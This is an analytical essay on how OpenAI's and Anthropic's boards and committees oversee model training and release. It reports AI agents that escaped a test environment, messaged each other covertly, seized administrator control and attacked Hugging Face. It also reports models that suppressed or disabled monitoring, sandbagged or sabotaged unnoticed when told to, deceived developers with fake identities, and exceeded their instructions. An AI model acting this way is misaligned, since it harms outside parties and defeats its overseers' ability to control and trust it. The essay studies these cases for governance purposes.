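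The SSC has "visibility into processes", may review decisions and may demand reports from Leadership. The framework gives the board the power to reverse a decision. If Altman approved the biology model against the SAG's advice, the committee could ask for both reports, question the SAG's chair and take the matter to the board. But the framework does not require Leadership to tell the committee about the disagreement or wait for its view before the launch. In December 2023, OpenAI said that safety reports would go to management and the board at the same time. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG's recommendations go to Leadership, so the directors depend more on the briefings OpenAI promised in September 2024.

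One provision does address the confusion over GPT-4 Turbo by having the SAG decide whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. A chief executive could no longer settle the question by telling another executive that the lawyers had cleared the model.

It is less clear who can change the framework. In September 2024 OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would approve a new safety framework for model launches. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to that framework and Leadership decides on them in the usual way. The two frameworks may be separate documents, but if they are the same one, the committee no longer controls the policy it is supposed to enforce.

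The April 2025 text also predates the PBC, so it refers to a single board and gives the SSC no power of its own to halt a release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version, and Not For Private Gain found in September that the April 2025 version was still in force. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it complies with new laws, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

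### A veto held by the Foundation

The SSC's power over the PBC is unusual because the SSC is not a committee of the PBC's board. The PBC's directors therefore cannot overrule or dissolve it by passing a resolution, as they could with a committee of their own. They would presumably need the Foundation to agree to change the contract, and the change would also have to comply with the promises to the attorneys general.

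A stockholder's claim that the PBC's directors abdicated by letting another organisation's committee block their decisions would probably fail. The veto covers only safety and security, so it is much narrower than Ken Moelis's eighteen approval rights. The Foundation is also a stockholder, so section 122(18) probably permits the contract. The PBC's directors still have their own duty of oversight. If they left model safety entirely to the SSC and asked for no reports, they would be relying on it much as Boeing's directors relied on the FAA.

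The strength of the veto depends on wording that OpenAI has not published. An approval right normally blocks a release until the holder agrees. A power to halt is weaker, because the release goes ahead unless the holder acts in time.

Suppose OpenAI schedules a launch for Thursday morning and the test results reach Kolter on Wednesday night. If the committee must approve the launch, the company has to wait while the committee reads the results. If the committee can only halt the launch, its part-time directors have a few hours to read the results, confer and object. The difference matters most if management doesn't tell the committee about the launch. Launching without the required approval would breach the contract, but the directors couldn't use a power to halt until they learned of the launch from the news.

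| Stage | Whose committee | Power over a release | If the committee does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The nonprofit's board, with employees as members | Recommend action to the board | The release goes ahead |
| September 2024 | The nonprofit's board, with no executives | Delay it, along with the full board | The release goes ahead |
| April 2025 framework | The nonprofit's board | Review the decision, which the board may reverse | The release goes ahead |
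| October 2025 agreements | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Require safeguards or halt the release | Depends on the contract |

Kolter himself described the committee's power modestly, telling O'Brien that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Taken literally, a request is weaker than an approval right or a power to halt. But he may have been describing a binding power politely, since management is unlikely to refuse a request from a committee that can insist on it.

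The SSC can make a release conditional on better security, but it cannot replace the PBC's head of security or chief executive. If management repeatedly ignored the committee, the Foundation could sue to enforce the contract, or remove the PBC's directors and appoint others who would dismiss the executives. Removing the directors would be about as drastic as the dismissal of November 2023, though the Foundation could at least cite a specific breach.

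### The two delays

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. However, Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that "many other times" it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

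This is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than receive briefings. Kolter's reference to a "final review" also suggests that OpenAI waits for the committee before releasing at least some models. If so, the committee may have something close to an approval right in practice, regardless of the contract's terms.

The evidence is still thin. Kolter was describing his own committee, and there is no public account of how many releases it reviewed, which models it delayed, for how long or why. Two delays in five reviews would suggest a demanding committee, while two in fifty might suggest a lenient one or a management that usually arrived well prepared. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

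### The clearance of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the framework at the Critical level. On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, and it disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The launch began two days later.

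The finding rested partly on demonstrations. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built a working attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page. In another test, it found and used two flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. In response, OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's evidence on the safeguards was mostly favourable. In a test that tried to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, though OpenAI had other filters as a further safeguard. In a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never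 did.

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. These findings should have worried the directors. OpenAI said the results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But monitoring was supposed to be the second layer of defence if Astra's training failed, and a director with both documents could reasonably have asked how well it would work in that case.

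Neither document mentions the SAG or the SSC. OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient, but did not say who had made the decision. Amelia Glaese, the vice-president overseeing safety work, and Saachi Jain, another safety executive, explained the decision to reporters, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated had the authority to decide on the release. The SSC should have been briefed on a launch this important, and it may have approved the release. Since the committee's proceedings are confidential, OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that the committee did nothing.

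A more serious objection is that the directors may have had no standard for judging a Critical model's safeguards. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI missed that deadline and improvised Astra's protections. If so, management was still working out the standard during the 25 days before it announced that Astra had met it. The company could fairly answer that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened those protections, and that in April 2025 nobody knew exactly what a Critical model would require. But if the SSC had approved a written standard in July, the directors could have compared management's judgment with it in September.

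On September 28, after Astra's launch, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In some simulations, it used fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so the findings may be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use. But they conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model to date. The SSC is supposed to receive reports on released models, and it could ask management to explain the discrepancy or restrict access to Astra until management had done so.

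### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On the day of the institute's report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Jain, the head of safety systems according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task.

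Neither account credits the board or the SSC with the decision. Most likely, management decided against the launch under its ordinary authority, in which case the committee had nothing to veto. The committee may also have objected privately, or executives may have expected it to. A credible veto can affect decisions without being used, because staff who know that a committee will ask hard questions may withdraw a weak proposal before the review.

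A decision not to release a model needs less oversight than a decision to release one, because it costs the company money and management can reverse it once the model improves. OpenAI gave up the release despite commercial pressure, the day before its annual developer conference and with some users promising to switch to Anthropic. The choice is good evidence that OpenAI's executives will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch.

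Jackson called the decision right but "seemingly unilateral". He objected to any private company deciding for itself whether a dangerous model is safe enough, and he wants governments to assess models instead. A stronger SSC would not satisfy him, because it would still be part of OpenAI.

The next release built on this work matters more for the directors. OpenAI plans to use the same base model in later versions of GPT-6 while it works on the failures. The SSC could require any successor to pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, plus some new ones, because a model can learn to pass familiar tests without becoming more honest.

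### Overlapping boards, staff and scope

In a September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain gave the committee some credit for the two delays but doubted that the SSC was independent or well equipped enough to supervise the PBC. It noted that every director on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The two directors OpenAI had added since the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

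Overlap has some advantages. A director who attends both boards hears about products early and does not depend on the PBC to pass on information. The mission-only rule also reduces the conflict on safety questions, because it requires the same judgment in both roles. But the same directors may have approved a budget that depends on an October launch. When they meet as the SSC in September, they would then have to decide whether to delay a launch they had planned on.

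The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He will attend the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. If the other members have not changed since November 2025, the committee now has five members, three of whom still sit on both boards.

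Christiano also adds expertise that the committee needed. He and Kolter can read an evaluation critically and notice what is missing. Christiano has evaluated frontier models for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He remains a senior technical adviser there and will recuse himself in that role from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In its announcement, the Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

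The committee's members cannot do all the checking themselves. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any staff, although the Foundation had hired people for its grant-making. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Removing the five employees in 2024 made the SSC more independent, but it took away most of the people who knew how OpenAI's tests worked. The remaining members can demand reports from Leadership, which made the decisions they are reviewing.

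Even a staff of three with access to the raw results could rerun a sample of the tests, talk privately to researchers who object to a release and tell the committee what was missing from the summary. The agreements already require the PBC to supply reasonable resources, and the staff would cost very little compared with a single large training run.

The scope of the committee's authority is still unsettled. Kolter told O'Brien that it covers everything from the security of model weights to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. The Foundation says that the SSC governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". Neither description establishes which decisions need the committee's consent. Whoever decides what counts as a safety issue also decides when the mission-only rule applies. A new chatbot personality might affect users' mental health but fall far below the framework's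 threshold for severe harm. Cutting the computing power reserved for safety research could weaken every later safeguard, but an executive might classify it as a budget decision.

Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the contract terms and the Foundation board's written resolution on the committee's powers. It also asks whether the committee would keep those powers after a stock-market listing. New investors may press for faster releases, so a clear answer before they buy shares would avoid a dispute later.

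OpenAI could answer many of these criticisms in the PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission, due in autumn 2026 under the agreements. The most useful addition would be a list of major releases, with the date the SSC received the test results for each, what it asked for and how long each release was held. The list need not reveal technical secrets. Because the PBC writes the report, the SSC should check the entries about its own work before publication.

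## Stopping a training run: OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the SSC's best-documented power, delaying releases, did not apply. Someone had to stop the tests instead, and OpenAI's staff had several chances to do so.

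### Two months of warnings

Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's August 26 technical report, which is the company's own account of its failure, though a fairly candid one. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They therefore did not cover the decisions staff made in May and June.

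The agents were supposed to work separately. On May 12 one of them left a message on an internal server asking for a file, and other agents soon began exchanging notes there. By May 26 agents had reached the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time an internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the internet access, but it is not publicly known whom the team told.

A security tool raised an alarm on June 27. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of a model's hacking skill, and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as an early warning, and it was probably the clearest one, because staff had already connected the alarm to the agents. But a hacking test is meant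 to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, so the alarm was harder to interpret at the time than in hindsight.

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the server. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The on-call responders had described it on June 27, so the information had stopped somewhere between them and their leaders, below the board of directors.

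Agents were back on the internet by July 8 and attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until July 20, while it was investigating a new alarm on its own systems.

### A rule for telling the directors

Suppose OpenAI had adopted the following rule in April 2026:

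- a. If a model in training or testing reaches a network or system that staff have closed to it, the head of security tells the SSC's chair within 24 hours.
- b. If responders trace an alarm to a model and let it keep running, they send the chair their reasons the same day.
- c. If a model takes control of a company system, staff stop the work, and it restarts only with the committee's approval.

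| Date | What staff knew | What they did | What the rule would have sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Apparently nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| May 26 | Agents were exchanging messages and had reached the internet | Let the work continue, as far as is known | A notice under (a) |
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test had caused an alarm | Let the test continue | Their reasons, under (b) |
| July 5 | Agents had administrator control of a server | Took it offline and began repairs | A notice under (a) |
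| July 7 | The rebuilt server was running | Resumed the evaluations | A request for approval, under (c) |
| July 11–13 | Nothing about the attack | Nothing | Nothing |
| July 20 | OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face | A notice under (a) |

The committee would have received three reports before it had to make a decision. The directors might not have thought the first was serious, and on June 27 a part-time director would probably have deferred to the staff on call. But nothing forced OpenAI to resume on July 7. Directors who read the three reports together would have seen that the agents had repeatedly gone beyond their limits. They could then have asked who would monitor the agents and whether the repairs would hold if the agents tried another route.

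OpenAI has acknowledged that the systems it uses to read models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident" (Not For Private Gain). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Specific events, such as a model reaching the internet, trigger the rule because people often misjudge how serious an event is. If OpenAI had told staff to report "serious" incidents, the committee might have heard nothing until July 20, because the leaders responsible did not think the incident was serious.

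One objection is that such a rule would send the directors too many notices. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If 80 incidents fell within six months, the chair would receive about three notices a week. One person could read those, but might skim an important one. A small staff could sort them, though the SSC is not known to have any. If directors can manage only one clause, it should be (c), which would apply much less often.

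### What the SSC knew

No public evidence shows that the SSC learned of any of these events before July 20. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures or had any part in the decisions. The committee was involved by July 21, when OpenAI (2026) announced the breach and promised a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee".

OpenAI's August report adds that the response teams reported regularly to executive leadership. It says the investigation and repairs are subject to review through the company's safety governance processes, and explains in general terms what the SAG and the SSC do. It does not give the date of any committee meeting or mention any question the directors asked or change they required. The directors may have done a great deal in private. But the review ought to settle whether management should have told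 the committee sooner, and the public cannot tell whether anyone asked.

The period after July 20 matters more for a *Caremark* claim, because the directors had by then seen a red flag. Their best defence would be minutes showing what they asked for next.

Some of this may come out in court. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. He claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. They don't depend on directors' duties to the company, but what the Foundation's committee knew could affect whether the Foundation shares any liability.

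### The July stops and the August restart

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on July 20. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work on the prototype's family of models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On July 29 staff shut down one more version of a model from the same family, which they had missed because it got little use. A board that orders a company to stop using a model should therefore ask for proof that the company has found every copy.

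The first pause in OpenAI's main training programme became public on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In this form of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It linked these steps to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

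OpenAI gave two somewhat different conditions for restarting the largest run. On August 18 it said it would first use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaved as intended. On September 1 it announced that it had restarted the run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. These requirements were mainly about the training environment, whereas the earlier condition was partly about the model itself. OpenAI may well have met both conditions, since it also reported that Astra followed safety restrictions better than earlier models. But it had published no measure of how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders cannot check whether the first condition was met, and a director would have needed a more precise standard than the public one to do so.

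Both announcements are unsigned company posts, and neither mentions approval by the board or the SSC. The directors may have approved the restart privately. If they did not, executives decided alone to resume the company's largest run of its kind, five weeks after learning that their agents had attacked another business.

A vote would have been practical because runs of that size are rare and this one had been on hold for weeks, which gave the directors time to meet. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips at $2 an hour, three idle days would cost $14.4 million. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A stronger objection to waiting is that it also delays useful work. OpenAI had too much work to move to its new, more secure environments all at once, so it put safety and alignment research first. A committee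 that delayed everything for a week would have delayed that research too.

### The stop that took two and a half hours

The next test of OpenAI's procedures came on September 20, when a model in training got past its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the timeline in Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026), the chatbot first replied at 9:50. The monitoring system raised its highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. Staff stopped the run by hand at 12:34.

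Detection worked well. But a rule OpenAI had published a month earlier gave staff 30 minutes to establish conclusively that such an alert was false, and otherwise expected them to pause the activity. Counting from the alert, the deadline was 10:32, and staff missed it by two hours. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. People seem to have taken the failure of the automatic stop as a sign that no stop was needed.

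This kind of failure is useful for a board to hear about because directors can follow it without understanding how the model got out. They can see that staff missed a 30-minute deadline by two hours, and ask who had the authority to decide.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools. In September the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, the Russian outlet The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A committee can verify that the models are cut off, but it cannot verify management's confidence. As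 with the August restart, no approval by the board or the SSC is on the public record.

In November OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop work, called Control Room. Each research job has an identification number, and before a model produces any output for the job, the software running the model checks whether that number is still authorised. A researcher or a monitoring system can cancel the authorisation. The job's program may keep running, but it stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it recovers, at least for work on the most advanced models.

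The kill switch would have removed the need to shut the run down by hand on September 20. It might not have ended the confusion, because the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system triggers the shutdown. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system and no figures on how often staff have used it. The SSC could ask for both and ask to see a drill.

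### Monitoring and safety cases

OpenAI now monitors training much more widely than it did in July. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass possible problems to more powerful automated reviewers, which can examine everything the model did and alert a person. In August the company said monitoring required roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A training programme that spent $100 million on running models to generate practice attempts would therefore spend about $20 million more on monitoring them. An executive who is short of chips would be tempted to cut monitoring, so directors could treat it like the safety allocation discussed earlier and allow only the board to reduce it.

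OpenAI tested the new system on the recorded activity from July, and it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after studying that attack, so the replay is an easier test than a new kind of escape would be. An alert also doesn't ensure that staff will stop a test, since they had one on June 27 and let the test continue. September's alert is better evidence of detection because it concerned a new incident. However, OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

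On September 28, OpenAI proposed a change that could give directors more information. Its proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI describes matching those industries' rigour as an "aspirational north star".

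OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They advise developers not to reward a model for cheating, and to attack the test environment repeatedly to find its weaknesses. They also recommend keeping records that nobody can alter, and having a system that alerts a person and pauses the run when it detects serious trouble. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

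A safety case for the July 7 restart might have begun with the claim that agents in the cyber evaluations could not reach the internet. The evidence would have been that staff had rebuilt the server and closed the route the agents had used. Writing this out would have made it easy to see that closing one route does not prove there are no others. The safety case would also have needed to cover what would happen if the claim were wrong, and OpenAI would not have had a good answer because no one was reading the agents' reasoning. A director could have spotted both weaknesses without knowing how to code.

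*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. It is not publicly known who approves them. If the team that wants to start a run also approves its safety case, the case may be little more than a record of the team's confidence. The SSC could not read every safety case, but it could approve the standard for all of them and read the full cases for the largest runs.

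### Can control over releases cover training?

A committee that controls releases has some indirect influence over training. It could refuse to approve any new model until management improved the test environment, and since OpenAI earns its money from released models, executives would have to listen. But the committee can do this only after someone tells it about the problem, which may already have harmed outsiders by then.

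A release review can also miss the danger because models run under different conditions in a released product than in internal testing. OpenAI ran the July evaluations without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls. A committee could therefore be right to approve a product even though the same model was dangerous in the laboratory.

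OpenAI's policies had a similar gap. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards during development only if a model reaches the Critical level. Staff have to test a model to learn whether it has reached that level, and in July the tests caused the harm. A safer rule would assume that a new model may be dangerous until tests show otherwise. The company's newer framework for legal compliance mostly covers models in external use, according to Not For Private Gain. European law leaves much the same gap because its duty to report serious incidents begins when a model goes on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

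Formally, the SSC oversees model development as well as deployment. But the public description of its powers specifically mentions only halting releases, so it is unclear whether the committee can forbid a training run.

On November 18 OpenAI came closer to describing how it oversees training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, so management can involve them but does not have to. A review between stages also may not cover a restart within the research stage, like the one on July 7.

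Under a policy OpenAI announced on September 16, an incident can qualify for publication even if it caused no harm and was not part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. No comparable rule for telling directors is public. The August report promises triggers for escalating incidents and clearer authority to pause work and approve its resumption. OpenAI could fill the gap by giving the SSC a role in that plan. Staff and automatic systems could still stop any run immediately, but the committee would approve the start of the largest runs and the restart of any run after a model had escaped its limits.

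The directors would still depend on management for most of their evidence, but outside evaluators could reduce that dependence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, including METR, which will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR sent its findings to the SSC and management at the same time, the committee could question a run while it was still under way.

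## Anthropic: executives decide, a board and a trust oversee

Anthropic's rules on who controls training are simpler than OpenAI's because they leave both training and release to two executives. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, gives these decisions to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy. The board approves changes to the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the directors but seldom votes on matters involving a model.

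### Who approves what

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Staff draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then give it "final review and approval" and "make the ultimate determination" on any development or deployment plans that follow. They must "promptly share" their decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the trust.

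A Risk Report needs "explicit approval" from the board and the trust only if marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a similar requirement in the February version.

| Decision | Chief executive and RSO | Board | Trust |
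|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the policy | Propose it ("proposed by") | Approves it ("approved by") | Consulted ("in consultation with") |
| An ordinary Risk Report | Approve it ("final review and approval") | Informed afterwards ("promptly share") | Informed afterwards ("promptly share") |
| A Risk Report that depends heavily on marginal risk | Approve it first | Must approve it ("explicit approval") | Must approve it ("explicit approval") |
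| Continued training | Decide ("ultimate determination") | Informed through the Risk Report | Informed through the Risk Report and regular briefings |
| Release | Decide ("ultimate determination") | Informed through the Risk Report | Informed through the Risk Report and regular briefings |
| Choosing outside reviewers | Management selects them | Consulted ("consult with") | Must approve them ("obtain the approval of") |

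The RSO's other duties include reviewing major contracts, making sure safety work has enough resources, and dealing with reports that staff have broken the policy. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, took over the post in October 2024. A co-founder can probably argue with the chief executive more freely than an ordinary employee, but he also gains when a launch goes well. The policy provides no way to settle a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive, and gives the board no say in appointing or dismissing the RSO.

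The RSO also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which presumably include whether marginal risk played a major or minor role in a decision. An executive who wants to go ahead may therefore help decide whether the board gets a vote. Directors who disagreed could say so when they received the report, but the model might already be in use by then.

Timing is another weakness, because Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for every release. If it published one on March 1 and released a much more capable model on March 20, it would have to publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy doesn't require anyone to send that analysis to the directors. The next full report might not come until September 1. The directors would surely hear about a major launch some other way, but the policy doesn't guarantee that they would hear beforehand, which was the problem with ChatGPT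 in 2022.

The board has a channel that partly bypasses management. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update on these reports. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves "a material safety risk", it must notify the board promptly. When a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one director must receive it.

Leaving the "ultimate determination" to executives is very probably lawful, though it may sound like abdication by the board. Nothing in the policy stops the directors from changing it or overruling the executives, so they retain the power that Delaware law requires them to keep. The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them. Read literally, this rule means that directors who wanted a veto over releases would have to wait for the executives to suggest it. Under Delaware law they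 would not have to wait, since a board can pass a resolution on its own initiative. But the policy contains no procedure for a board that wants to stop a release, so the directors would have to improvise.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy gave the board a more technical job than it has now, approving the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. That is a fair reason not to have directors vote on every test, but they could still approve the standard the tests must meet.

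### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and described it as an independent body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The board chose the first trustees. Under the 2023 design, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither the chief executive nor the investors can appoint a friendly trustee. The current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Trustees who joined later include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

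The trust's main power comes from Class T stock, which carries no right to profits. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, and this was due to rise in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By November 2026 the trust held a single Class T share that elects four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust can also remove the directors it elects.

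The trustees' rights to information have grown. The 2023 design entitled them to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, which would cover a merger but probably not a product launch. In April 2026, Anthropic amended its policy to require regular briefings for the trust on training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses, though the policy doesn't specify how often. The same amendment let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and gave them approval over the reviewers. This helps because most trustees are not AI researchers, and they can now get a second opinion from people with no financial interest in Anthropic.

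Stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the trustees' position is less secure than it looks. The 2023 design allowed this if a large enough supermajority agreed. Anthropic called the provision a failsafe for an experimental body. There is a good argument for having one, because the trustees choose their own successors and could otherwise go badly wrong with nobody able to correct them.

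According to the company's prospectus for its share offering, the seven co-founders control Founder LLC, which holds one Class F share. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore outvote all public investors combined. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on certain special matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI commentator thezvi writes that those votes depend almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

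This gives a formal vote to much the same alliance that defeated OpenAI's directors in November 2023. If Anthropic's trustees tried to force out a popular chief executive, the founders and staff might be able to use their votes instead of threats. Employees are probably better informed than distant shareholders, and a pledge to charity reduces their personal interest in a high share price. But many of them work for the executives the trust is supposed to check.

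During the revolt at OpenAI, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He was right that the structures differ. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust itself cannot dismiss Amodei. But the trust elected four of the seven directors, and a board majority can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive, so those four could vote to remove him and then face the same revolt.

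### Choosing directors and approving releases

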